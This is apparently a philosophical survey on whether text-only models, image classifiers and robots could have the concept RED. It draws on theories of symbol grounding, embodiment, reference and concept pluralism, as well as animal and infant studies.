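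Harnad expected neural networks to be good at finding the features that members of a category share. An image classifier has roughly the link between words and things that a dictionary lacks, but it cannot combine its label "red" with other labels to form descriptions. A text-only model can combine words but cannot pick out the things they name. *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), a post on Harnad's blog, includes a summary of his case by the chatbot DeepSeek, which describes models like itself as manipulating symbols without any experience to anchor them. A robot could meet Harnad's requirement if it could both combine words and pick out the things they name.

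Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a newer version of the dictionary example in 2020. In their version, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of the castaways. Bender and Koller thought that a question about building a coconut catapult would expose the octopus. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they suppose instead that the castaways never notice the change. Harnad's question remains, because even perfect answers would not by themselves make the octopus's word "coconut" stand for coconuts.

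### Thinking as a partial re-run of seeing

Lawrence Barsalou's *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999) argues that concepts are made of stored traces of perception. When someone attends to a tomato's colour, her brain stores a trace of the activity involved in seeing that colour, without the rest of the scene. This trace joins others from red things such as bricks and fire engines to form what Barsalou calls a simulator. Thinking about red means using the simulator to re-run part of that activity. The re-run may be sketchy or unconscious.

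Shea treats RED as a label that gives access to sensory information. For Barsalou, the simulator itself is the concept, with no separate label. He tries to explain even TRUTH this way. A person simulates a red tomato on the table, looks at the table and finds that what she sees matches the simulation. Her concept of truth draws on many such experiences. This kind of explanation is harder to believe for ELEVEN or PRIME NUMBER.

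By this standard, a text-only model has no visual states to reactivate. An image classifier has internal states that come from pictures, but in normal use it needs another picture to reactivate them. A robot that stored its own camera and motor states and reactivated them to plan would have concepts, which would differ from ours to the extent that its sensors did. Barsalou's theory is mainly about people, though. Chalmers writes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts, whose format belongs to no particular sense.

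### Abstract concepts on loan from bodily ones

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue that everyday metaphors are ways of thinking as well as speaking. We say that prices rise, that someone defends a position in an argument, and that a theory has foundations. A child who watches water being poured sees the level rise as the amount increases, and comes to think of quantity in terms of height.

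They explain categories in terms of containers. If a brick is in a box and the box is in a room, the brick is in the room. On their view, we use the same bodily knowledge to infer that a scarlet thing, which is in the class of red things, is also in the class of coloured things. So the inference that Brandom used to distinguish a person from a parrot would depend on bodily experience of containers. They also hold that RED depends on the body more directly, because colours arise from light and surfaces together with our eyes and brains.

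The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in 1996 that a metaphor cannot supply the whole structure of an abstract concept. Someone who thinks of arguments as wars knows that arguments involve attacks but not tanks, so she must already know something about arguments that did not come from the metaphor. Forming a concept is also different from possessing one. A child may need experience with glasses of water to form the concept MORE, but may not need that experience to keep the concept.

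Lakoff and Johnson could grant that a text-only model uses "rise" correctly when describing prices, since text is full of such metaphors, but the model has none of the experience the metaphors come from. An image classifier lacks both the experience and the metaphors. A robot that filled glasses and packed boxes would have some of the experience, and one built to work in orbit, where there is no up or down, might form different abstract concepts.

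### Things that matter

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people handle everyday situations without consulting facts and rules. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without first working out what the light means. If she relied on stored facts about red, she would need further facts about which of them mattered at a junction, and then facts about when to use those. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have skilled bodies and needs, so they already see a situation as calling for a certain action.

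Enactivists extend this to simpler organisms. They hold that a living thing gives its surroundings significance by keeping itself alive. Evan Thompson's example is sugar, which is food only for an organism that can digest it. Similarly, a berry's redness signals something good only to an animal that eats berries. Whether anything is red doesn't matter to a text-only model or an image classifier, or to an ordinary robot that sorts berries, even though the robot sees and handles them. Enactivists would require a robot that had to keep itself going, and Dreyfus would require one with practised skills and concerns similar to ours.

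Animals' needs explain why they distinguish ripe berries from unripe ones, but it is less clear that thinking about red requires having needs. Someone in a deep depression may find that nothing matters to her and still notice that the curtains are red. An enactivist can reply that her body still regulates itself and that she acquired the concept when things did matter to her. This reply makes the view easier to defend but greatly weakens the link between needs and any particular thought.

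| | Text-only model | Image classifier | Robot with a camera and an arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harnad | has symbols without grounding | has sensory categories without a system of symbols | could have grounded symbols |
| Barsalou | lacks concepts of the human kind | has sensory states but does not re-run them | could have concepts if it re-ran its own states |
| Lakoff and Johnson | has metaphors without their bodily source | has neither | could have some of the source |
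| Dreyfus and the enactivists | has nothing that matters to it | has nothing that matters to it | usually fails as well |

### Activity that may only accompany a thought

Reading the word "kick" often activates brain areas that control the legs. In 2008 the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that such findings support Barsalou less than they seem to. Pavlov's dog salivated when it heard the bell, but that does not show that salivating was part of how it recognised the sound. Similarly, activity could spread from an abstract concept of kicking to the motor system after the reader has understood the word.

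They suggested that a concept has an abstract core, and that sensory and motor information enriches the concept when we use it. On their view, someone without that information would still have the concept RED, but a poorer version of it.

This is a good reply to anyone who defends Barsalou's theory with brain scans, and it weakens any attempt to support Lakoff and Johnson with them. But it does not solve Harnad's problem, since an abstract core for RED needs a connection with red things as much as any other symbol does. It also does not answer Dreyfus, whose argument was not about the format of concepts.

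### A thinker with no senses at all

Chalmers disputes the claim that a being can think only if it has at some time been able to sense. He defines sensing broadly to include any input from outside, any sensory experience, any image-like representation and the bodily senses. His opponents therefore need to defend only the claim that thinking requires at least one of these.

A pure thinker would have none of them, now or in the past. Its ancestor is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence in empty air with his sight veiled and his limbs apart, and is still aware that he exists. The floating man can see and feel but is prevented from doing so, so he is not quite a pure thinker. Chalmers asks us instead to imagine an AI system that has no inputs and thinks about arithmetic, perhaps proving that there are infinitely many primes. His argument is roughly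 this:

1. We can conceive of such a system without any obvious contradiction.
2. What we can conceive of in this way is possible, unless something defeats the inference.
3. Nothing we know of defeats it.
4. So thinking does not require sensing.

The third step needs the most support. The discovery that all concepts have sensory parts could defeat the argument. Chalmers accepts that some concepts do, but thinks the evidence on human mathematical concepts strongly favours an amodal format. He adds that even if all human concepts were sensory, this would not show that other minds must be the same. He responds similarly to the claims that all thought involves the body or bodily action, which he finds plausible for some thoughts but much less so for the thought that two plus two is four.

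An enactivist would probably object to the first step. If significance comes only from needs, then we are imagining a machine that produces proofs and wrongly describing it as thinking. Chalmers's partial answer is that a system meeting all our ordinary requirements for thinking either thinks or does something just as good. But this assumes that having needs is not one of those requirements.

He thinks a pure thinker could have TWO and other logical, mathematical and causal concepts, and so could entertain hypotheses about the structure of the world, but could not fully have RED. He compares such a thinker with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room.

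Chalmers argues that adding language would let a pure thinker think about water or Barack Obama, because other speakers connect its words with them. This "pure thinker/talker" receives and produces sentences, as a language model does. It could also use "red" knowledgeably by relying on those speakers, but its grasp would be incomplete. The same reasoning implies that a person blind from birth has only an incomplete grasp of the concept RED, which an inferentialist would deny.

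Chalmers therefore defeats the general sensory arguments that a system without senses has no concepts at all, but he agrees with part of what Harnad and Barsalou would say about RED in particular. In a short reply to Dreyfus, he grants that a text-only model lacks bodily know-how, but cites work in which brief further training adapted such a model's representations for controlling a body. He takes this to suggest that the gap is not huge. Even if he is right about skill, it remains open whether anything would matter to the resulting robot.

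He also notes that a computer can turn an image file into text, and that a powerful text-only model might process the text as well as a multimodal model processes the image. If so, it is hard to see why only the multimodal model should have sensory concepts. He is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model processing such a file might have them too.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that much of this debate confuses different things called grounding. They call Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem when it applies to neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, which would apply to the concept RED as follows.

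| Kind | What connects with what |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | a representation of red with red things |
| Sensorimotor | a representation of red with sensory or motor representations in the same system |
| Relational | "red" with "scarlet", "coloured" and other words |
| Communicative | one speaker's use of "red" with another's, as they settle what they mean |
| Epistemic | "red" with stored information, such as a database of paints |

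Only referential grounding reaches the world. The others connect representations with further representations, or speakers with speakers whose words must already mean something. So Harnad's own solution is incomplete, because a picture of a tomato inside a robot also needs something that makes it a picture *of* a tomato. (Harnad could answer that his categorical representations come from sorting real things and being corrected, which is already a link with the world.)

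They illustrate the difference with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers train a network on the recordings of millions of people to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect "red" with a huge number of sights and movements, but like a text-only model, it would have learned only from data that people produced while interacting with the world.

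A match between structures is not enough for reference either. Suppose the hues lie on a circle, and a model has learned only the distances between them. If *d* is the distance between two hues at angles *x* and *y*, then turning the circle by any angle *k* changes none of the distances:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*x* + *k*, *y* + *k*)

So the distances alone cannot determine whether a given point stands for red or green. Real colour space is less regular than a circle, which rules out many such rotations, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think mappings between two structures are generally too easy to find.

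### How training could connect a state with the world

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. First, a state must be causally related to something in the world in a way that makes it carry information about that thing. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Dretske and Neander developed this kind of theory for animals.

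Text can satisfy the causal condition, because people who see red things write about them. Most of us are connected with enriched uranium only in this indirect way. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to posttraining, in which people rank a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness. Suppose a model is asked what colour ripe tomatoes are, and people rank "red" above "blue" because it is true. Training then preserves internal states that carry correct information about colours. If one of those states later leads the model to call a ripe lime red, that state has failed at what training selected it to do, so it misrepresents the lime.

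But the people who rank answers reward whatever they believe to be true. If most of them thought that flamingos hatch pink, training would favour that answer, although the chicks are grey. The history of selection therefore seems to fit the function of tracking people's opinions about colour as well as it fits the function of tracking colour, which is the disjunction problem again. One could reply that the company told its raters to reward the truth, but then the content depends on people's intentions, which Fodor objected to in Dretske's theory of learning.

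In a blog post on the final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough without posttraining. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game can form internal states that track the board and affect the next prediction. The case for colour is weaker, because no rules connect sentences about tomatoes to the colour of tomatoes as tightly as the rules of a game connect moves to positions.

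They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands does not change what the model's states are about. They consider newer robots, such as those using Google's Gemini Robotics models, more interesting because training selects some of the robots' internal states for helping them act successfully. In a robot trained to fetch red cups, for example, a state could have the function of carrying information about red, and that function would not depend on anyone's opinion of a sentence.

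A commenter on the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some of these states have content, because they do not claim that having content amounts to understanding or to having a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore raises the question of why referential grounding matters if it is not evidence of understanding. For the concept RED, referential grounding would give a model a state that can be right or wrong about what is red. The model might still be unable to use that state freely in thoughts, which even Fodor required for a concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the model's categories may not match human ones.

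If their argument works, it answers Harnad directly. It does not address Barsalou's claim about what human concepts are made of, or Lakoff and Johnson's about where abstract concepts come from. It also does not refute Dreyfus's argument, since a state can have a function without anything mattering to the system that contains it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only referential grounding bears on the grounding problem, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

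### Reference passed on through words

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends a simpler account of how a language model's words could refer. According to Kripke, a name refers to a person because someone gave it to her and others picked it up from one another, even if some of them know almost nothing about her. Koch argues that a language model can inherit reference from its training text in the same way. He applies this to proper names and to a much wider class that he calls paradigm terms. "Red" plausibly belongs in that class, because people explain it by pointing to samples.

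Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did. Koch assumes that current models have no mental states, at least not in our sense, so he cannot rely on their having such intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, his solution is that training can replace these intentions because it shapes a model to continue existing patterns of use. They also describe Pepp's bolder view that mechanical repetition is enough. A model's ability to coin names is harder to explain. If it draws a picture out of typed characters and names one part, no earlier speaker has used that name for that part. Lederman and Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that we might credit a model with intentions if doing so best explains its behaviour.

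On Koch's argument, the octopus can refer to coconuts because it got the word from people who had handled them. The argument partly answers Harnad, but it is about words, and a word can refer even when whatever produced it has no concepts. Brandom's parrot also learned "red" from English speakers, so if Pepp is right, its squawk may refer to red. Barsalou, Lakoff and Johnson, and Dreyfus could accept everything Koch says about reference and still deny that the model has the concept RED.

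### Which positions are open

Søgaard sorts views on whether language models have inferential semantics, whether they have reference, and where any reference comes from. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Inferential semantics | Source of reference | Held by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | none | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| yes | none | Baggio and Murphy |
| yes | the model's internal structure | Søgaard, in earlier work |
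| yes | links with human speakers | Koch |
| yes | human feedback, so chatbots only | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| yes | internal structure and links with speakers | Søgaard |

He treats these as answers to four yes-or-no questions, which allow 16 combinations. Four are impossible because external links cannot give reference both to all models and to chatbots only. Three more seem impossible because Søgaard equates inferential semantics with having a world model, so a model cannot have reference through a world model without inferential semantics. That leaves nine combinations, while the table contains six.

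Two of the extra positions allow reference without inference, either for all models or just for chatbots. Someone who agreed with Pepp about repetition but doubted that models infer anything could hold the version that covers all models. On the remaining position, words can refer in any model through its internal structure, but only in chatbots through links with speakers. For example, "red" might refer in any model that had learned how the colours are arranged, but "Obama" only in a chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière are also harder to place exactly, now that they think text prediction alone may sometimes be enough.

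None of the four questions is about senses, skills or needs. Bender and Koller's position fits Harnad's dictionary argument well, but Barsalou could accept any row and add that people's concepts have a different format. An enactivist could agree with Søgaard that a model's word "red" refers to red and supports the right inferences, but still deny that the model has the concept, on the grounds that it has no use for anything red.

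## The view that the word "concept" covers several things

Søgaard and an enactivist could agree about everything a text-only model does with the word "red" and still disagree about whether it has the concept RED, perhaps because they mean different things by "concept". In *Concepts are Containers* (2024), O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak use Chalmers's distinction between verbal and substantive disputes. A verbal dispute may end once people notice that they are using a word differently, whereas in a substantive dispute they use it the same way and disagree about the facts.

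Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that there is no single correct account of what it takes to have a concept. Pluralists accept several definitions. Others treat having a concept as a matter of degree, and eliminativists would prefer that scientists stop using the word "concept".

### Several definitions at once

Shea considers "concept" a theoretical term that researchers can define in different ways, as long as they say what each definition explains. One definition could require only that representations combine freely. Young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would then have concepts. Another could also require the other abilities that people use in deliberation, such as controlling their attention and monitoring their own thinking. A child who met only the first definition would have the concept RED in that sense, but we could not conclude that she can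 choose a paint by imagining the kitchen at dusk.

Shea's pluralism is less permissive than it sounds, because he starts from examples rather than a definition. He points to the representations people use in deliberation and asks what they are like. If they turned out not to combine freely, he would say he had been wrong about concepts, not that people had none.

Brandom is a pluralist to the extent that he lets people call mere labels concepts, provided they do not treat them as descriptions. For example, a car company might say that its classifier has the concept RED, meaning only that it labels red things reliably. But if the company concluded that the classifier knows a red light is a reason to stop, it would be relying on a more demanding definition, which the classifier may not meet.

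### Lists that a system can meet in part

Ants carry their dead out of the nest, but this doesn't show that they have the concept DEATH. Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, explains that dead ants give off oleic acid, and that ants will remove anything sprayed with it, including a live ant. Philosophers have therefore proposed lists of what an animal needs to have a concept, besides the ability to tell things apart.

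Meini and Paternoster (2005), in *A Bottom-Up Approach to Concept Possession*, list four conditions:

1. Abstraction: the system picks out some features of things and ignores others.
2. Directedness: it has an internal pattern that regularly goes with something in the world and links the stimulus to the behaviour.
3. Multimodality: it can detect the same feature through more than one sense.
4. Off-line processing: memory or imagination can activate the representation when the thing is absent, and the representation can be active without causing an action.

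Meini and Paternoster arrive at this list by comparing animals. A rat that drinks coffee and later gets a stomach ache will avoid coffee the next day. If it eats sugar between the coffee and the stomach ache, it avoids sugar instead. They think the rat represents a category of things to avoid, which involves abstraction and directedness. Vervet monkeys run into the trees both when they see a leopard and when they hear another monkey's leopard alarm, so they also show multimodality. But their reaction is rigid, because the alarm only ever makes them flee.

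Macaques have brain cells that fire both when the macaque grasps something and when it sees another animal grasp it. When the macaque is only watching, these cells can fire without making it move. This meets half of the fourth condition. Whether a macaque can also activate such a representation from memory is an open question.

Meini and Paternoster say that a system has concepts if and only if it meets all four conditions, and admit that this is partly a stipulation. They then suggest that the abilities lie on a continuum, with "proto-concepts" at one end and full concepts at the other. They call it a sort of chauvinism to recognise only full concepts as concepts.

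RED does not easily meet the third condition, because only sight detects colour directly. If hearing an alarm counts as a second way for a vervet to recognise a leopard, hearing the word "red" might count as a second way for a person to recognise red. But then a solitary animal could not have RED, even if it met the other conditions. Dretske, the source of this condition, also allowed a system to use different cues within one sense, which suits colour better.

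Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, offer a different list, which they base largely on Pepperberg's parrot Alex. As Battaglino (2013), in *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje*, presents it, a system has conceptual representations if:

1. it represents objects as distinct from their properties, and so can identify an object again;
2. it can represent other properties of the same object;
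3. its representations are fairly stable and do not depend only on the immediate stimulus;
4. it has a minimal semantic net, in which, for example, red is a colour and differs from shapes and materials.

Alex answered questions about colour and shape correctly about 80% of the time. He saw the same object whichever question he heard, so the sight of it alone could not have determined his answer. A dog called Rico learned the names of up to 200 objects, but Newen and Bartels do not think this shows that he could classify them. They also distinguish conceptual representations from propositional ones, which combine at least two concepts and depend even less on the stimulus. Their example is the bonobo Kanzi, who learned to combine symbols to describe events and express what he wanted.

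The table applies their conditions for RED to an image classifier with the labels "red", "green", "round" and "square".

| Condition | Does the classifier meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Objects distinct from their properties | No. It gives the label "red" to both a tomato and a fire engine, but has nothing that stands for either object apart from its properties. |
| Other properties of the same object | Partly. It has scores for shapes, but they do not show whether a picture contains a red ball and a green box or a green ball and a red box. |
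| Independence from the immediate stimulus | No. The same picture always produces the same scores. |
| Red as a colour | Unclear. "Red" competes with "round" in the same way as with "green", though the network may group the colours together internally. |

Engineers could add an input that tells the network to report either colour or shape. For the third condition, *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* requires that such an input stand for a category and not merely switch the system from one response to another. Researchers could test this by leaving purple out of the training on the new input and then checking whether the "colour" setting still made the network report purple.

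Adding up such results to say that a system has, for example, half a concept would be a mistake. A classifier has abstraction and directedness, but no off-line processing. A text-only model has no senses, but it can process sentences about red when nothing red is present, which is at least similar to off-line processing. Neither is further along Meini and Paternoster's continuum than the other, because they have different abilities.

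A graded view can still set a minimum. Monsó points out that children take about ten years to master the concept DEATH, though adults credit them with some understanding before then. She examines seven components of the scientific concept, including that every living thing dies and that death has a bodily cause. She requires only two for a minimal concept: that the dead lose the abilities typical of the living, and that they do not regain them. An animal that expects a dead companion to get up at any moment does not meet this minimum. Researchers can therefore investigate whether an animal has the concept by studying what it expects.

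### Whether scientists should stop using the word

The best-known argument for eliminating concepts from psychology is in Machery's *Doing without Concepts* (2009). By a concept he means a body of knowledge that a person stores in long-term memory and uses by default. A person's knowledge of red could take several forms:

- a prototype, which summarises what red things are typically like;
- exemplars, which are memories of particular red things, such as the front door of her childhood home;
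- a theory, which explains things, for instance why tomatoes turn red as they ripen.

Psychologists have offered each of these as an account of what concepts are. Machery argues that a person typically has several of them for the same category, that they have very little in common, and that people use them in different mental processes. Someone might use a prototype to judge whether a curtain is red, for example, and a theory to explain why a tomato is still green.

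Machery defines a natural kind as a class whose members have enough in common that scientists can discover many things about all of them by studying some. He argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories do not form such a class. For instance, a discovery about how people store exemplars may not apply to theories. He concludes that psychologists would do better to drop "concept" and use the more specific terms.

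Gualtiero Piccinini and Jim Virtel reply that there is not enough evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in different processes. According to Virtel's *A Response to Machery's Response*, Machery answered by weakening his argument. The evidence is hard to interpret because comparing a curtain with an average of remembered reds will often give the same answer as comparing it with each remembered red.

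In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, Weiskopf (2010) argues that the evidence supports pluralism rather than elimination. He also defends the traditional view that concepts are parts of thoughts. Machery rejects this view, but Weiskopf argues that much of Machery's own theory presupposes it. The view is relevant here because Evans and Fodor were asking about the parts of thoughts. Even if people store knowledge about red in three very different forms, some part of the thought that the tomato is red must still represent red.

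O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak try to keep a single meaning of "concept" for both psychology and philosophy. They compare a concept to a DVD. Someone who calls a DVD boring means the film on it, and someone who points to a list of titles and says "Pick one of those DVDs" means a title, but the DVD itself is neither. In their view, a concept is likewise a container for knowledge about one category, and psychologists usually talk about its contents while philosophers usually talk about its label.

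This explains how the two groups could use the word differently and still be talking about the same thing. But O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak also hold that a concept's contents determine what it refers to, as the furniture in a room determines whether it is a bedroom. The shopper and the physicist store very different information about red, so we still need to know how much that information can differ before they have different concepts.

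In *Eliminating the "concept" concept*, Harnad (2010) agrees with Machery and would replace concepts with category-detectors and category-names, which is similar to his answer to the dictionary problem. A sighted adult has both a detector and a name for red, but we would still want to know whether the two are connected. We would also want to know whether a text-only model's name for red refers to anything.

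Dropping the word "concept" ends some disputes but not others. Suppose one person says that a classifier has the concept RED because it sorts red things, and another denies it because the classifier draws no inferences. If they agree that it does the sorting but not the inferring, they can stop arguing. But if one of them thinks that a network that sorts well will also draw the right inferences, they disagree about what the network can do. Changing the vocabulary also doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because we would still have to explain why a detector's state represents red rather than red or dim orange.

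### How to make a claim precise

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose a framework for claims about what machines understand, which can also be used for concepts. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observations. EQUATION uses the formula

*d* = ½*gt*²

where *d* is the distance, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table has entries for two and three seconds and none for two and a half, LOOK-UP cannot answer for that time, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres.

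One scientist may say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scores higher. Another may prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. They agree about what both systems do, but the first thinks understanding consists in performing well, while the second treats performance only as evidence of something inside the system. Chen and colleagues call the first account ability-based and the second model-based. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the relevant ability includes handling new cases.

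Either account can include further requirements, such as the etiological requirement that the system have the right history. Chen and colleagues use the example of a classifier that outputs "class 949". We could examine which features of a picture produce this output, or which pictures receive it. We could also look at the training pictures for this class, which showed strawberries. If nearly all the strawberries were ripe, the classifier might also give this label to a red pebble. On an etiological view, we could call that a mistake about strawberries rather than a correct response to red.

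The other possible requirement is phenomenological, meaning that the system must have certain experiences. For the concept RED, this could exclude a person blind from birth and any machine without experiences.

Chen and colleagues recommend five steps for evaluating a claim about understanding. For the claim that a classifier has RED, they might go as follows:

1. Specify the system: is it the trained network alone, or the network together with the fruit-packing machine that uses its output?
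2. Specify the target: is it the redness of objects in daylight photographs, or colour in general?
3. Say which abilities or internal states count, and whether history or experience matters.
4. Check the evidence against the claim, and narrow the claim if necessary. A high test score does not directly show what is inside the network, and a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found.
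5. State the resulting claim.

The result might be that the network alone can separate red objects from others in daylight photographs, including kinds of object not in its training set. This is a smaller claim than "The classifier has RED", but people who disagree about concepts can agree on how to test it.

The procedure does not determine which account to choose. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends partly on our purpose. Performance may matter most in a tool, internal structure in a system we study to learn about intelligence, and history or experience in a system that acts as a companion or therapist. So a packing company may need only a reliable sorter, while a psychologist using the same network to study human colour concepts would need to know how it sorts.

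### Abilities that stand or fall together

However, some definitions may be better than others regardless of our purposes. Shea allows that there might be a sharp natural kind close to what we call concepts. If one mechanism were responsible for drawing inferences from "red", combining it freely and using it when nothing red is present, a definition that grouped these abilities together would be more useful than an arbitrary list. Finding one of them in a system would then be a good reason to expect the others.

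Suppose researchers test 100 networks for two of these abilities, and 50 pass each test. If the abilities were unrelated, we would expect about 25 to pass both (0.5 × 0.5 × 100). If 48 passed both, the abilities would clearly tend to occur together. But this could be because larger networks are better at everything, so an experiment on a single network would be more informative. Researchers could disrupt its representation of red and check whether recognition, inference and combination all got worse for red but not for green. They could also teach it the word "gules" using only pictures, then check whether it inferred that gules things are coloured and used the word in new combinations.

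If these abilities often occurred separately, that would count against grouping them under one definition. There is already some evidence against grouping all of Meini and Paternoster's conditions, because on their account vervets have multimodality without off-line processing. The sorting machine that Camp's condition excludes also has one ability without another, since it combines representations but cannot use them off-line. Neither case rules out a smaller group of abilities that usually occur together.

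Such a group might also exist in people but not in machines. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed with a score in the top 10%. A high score is good evidence that a law student has other abilities a lawyer needs, but it may not be good evidence that a language model has them. Similarly, if a child can explain that a red light means stop, we can usually expect her to recognise one, but we would have to test a network for each ability separately.

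## Whether a concept can be formed first and connected later

A baby can tell red things from others years before she can say that whatever is red is coloured. If having RED requires having COLOURED and GREEN and knowing something about lighting, as Sellars held, she doesn't have RED yet. But each of those other concepts presumably requires further ones, so it is hard to see how she could acquire any of them first. Anyone who thinks concepts need integration has to explain how a child acquires her first concepts.

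### Habits first, concepts later

Sellars's answer, as with John's neckties, is that "piecemeal habits of response" come first and the concepts later, as a group.

The same puzzle arises for knowledge. Sellars holds that John, the necktie seller, can know by looking that a tie is green only if he also knows that his saying "green" in ordinary light is a reliable sign of green things. His evidence for this must come from earlier observations, which would seem to need evidence of their own, and so on without end. Sellars replies that the earlier episodes need not have been knowledge when they happened. John must now remember that a leaf was green when he called it green last spring, but he need not have known it then. Similarly, an adult may remember a smell from her childhood and only then realise that it was diesel.

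Wittgenstein makes a similar remark in *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life. He writes that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions rather than a single one, and that "Light dawns gradually over the whole." Concepts may likewise emerge gradually as a system, with no single concept coming first.

Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, argues that spreading the learning of language and concepts over three years does not help if the child cannot take the first step. On his reading, Sellars, Brandom and John McDowell hold that something can serve as a reason only for a person who can already relate it to other reasons, which requires understanding a language. But learning a language seems to involve using something as evidence, for instance that people say "red" when they point to tomatoes. On these assumptions, a child without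 language could not use this as evidence, so she could never learn a language or acquire a concept. Since children obviously do both, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

Sellars addresses that step by distinguishing rules about how things ought to be from rules about what to do. Parents know that their daughter ought to end up calling red things "red", and they correct her until she does, although she doesn't know any rule herself. Nelson objects that this explains how her behaviour comes to fit the rule, but not how she comes to act on an understanding of it.

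His own solution treats the first step as purely causal. Training changes the child until she can respond to reasons, and she doesn't need reasons for changing. This seems right, and it preserves most of Sellars's view, because a learner doesn't have to be able to cite the causes of an ability as evidence. But Nelson points out that it also removes the argument that only language could produce the ability. If causes are enough, an animal with a sufficiently complex social life might acquire concepts too.

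### Isolated concepts first

Atomists hold that the child has RED, or at least the state that will serve as RED in her thoughts, as soon as red things reliably cause that state in the right way. On this view, she can acquire COLOURED a year later or never, so there is no regress.

However, Fodor had a puzzle about the first concept. Suppose a child learns RED by guessing what the things people call "red" have in common and then testing her guess. The correct guess is that they are red, and she cannot make it unless she already has RED. She could build the guess out of simpler concepts if RED had parts, but Fodor thought it had none. In the 1970s he concluded that such concepts must be innate. In his 1998 book he suggested instead that experience with typical examples causes a mind like ours to form the link with the property. On this later view, he too treats the first step as causal rather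 than as a piece of reasoning.

The two sides can therefore agree that a child responds to red things first and draws inferences about them later. They disagree about whether those inferences add beliefs to a representation that already meant red, as an atomist thinks, or turn something that was not a concept into one, as Sellars holds. It would help to know whether the early representation stays the same once the child starts drawing the inferences.

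### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck when a photograph contained a person and not to peck when it didn't. The training used more than 1,200 colour slides, and the people in them were clothed or naked, alone or in groups, and often partly hidden behind trees or cars. The birds also sorted slides they had never seen. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable obtained similar results with trees, bodies of water and one particular woman.

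The new slides were essential to the experiment because pigeons remember pictures very well. In 1984, William Vaughan and Sharon Greene showed that pigeons could learn which of 320 photographs led to food even when the sorting was arbitrary.

It is less clear what the birds use to sort new pictures. In 1980, John Cerella trained pigeons to pick out Charlie Brown from other cartoon characters, and they went on pecking when he cut the figure up and rearranged the pieces. In 1988, Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to pick out pictures of people, as Herrnstein and Loveland had done with pigeons. The monkeys did well, but they also responded to pictures with reddish patches, including one of a piece of watermelon, so their supposed concept of a person may have been closer to a concept of red.

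Even a bird that used the right features might only be labelling. Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, quotes Colin Allen and Marc Hauser's example of a person who can sort distributors from other engine parts by shape but doesn't have the concept of a distributor.

Pigeons can also connect pictures after learning them individually. In 1988 Vaughan divided 40 photographs of trees arbitrarily into two sets of 20 and gave pigeons food for pecking at one set. Once the birds had learned this, he repeatedly switched which set earned food. Eventually they needed only the first few pictures of a session to work out how to respond to the rest. No visible feature separated the sets, so the birds must have linked the pictures within each one. This resembles a very small inference that if one picture earns food today, the others in its set will too. The link seems to have been added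 without changing what the birds already knew, since they had to recognise the individual photographs before and after it formed. But they had first learned about individual pictures, not a category such as TREE, so the experiment is only an indirect guide to what happens when a category representation acquires links.

### What infants group together

Babies group colours before they know any words for them. Alice Skelton and colleagues (2017) repeatedly showed infants aged four to six months one hue and then showed it beside a new one. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. How long they looked suggested that they divided the hues into five groups, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

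Children take surprisingly long to name colours, even though this looks like an isolated concept RED that only needs a name. Two-year-olds often answer "What colour is it?" with the wrong colour word. They have learned that colour words answer the question before learning which colour each word names. Katie Wagner, Karen Dobkins and David Barner (2013) found that many early mistakes follow a pattern, such as using one word for several neighbouring colours. If a child calls oranges "red", her word covers a wider range of colours than the category she probably formed at five months.

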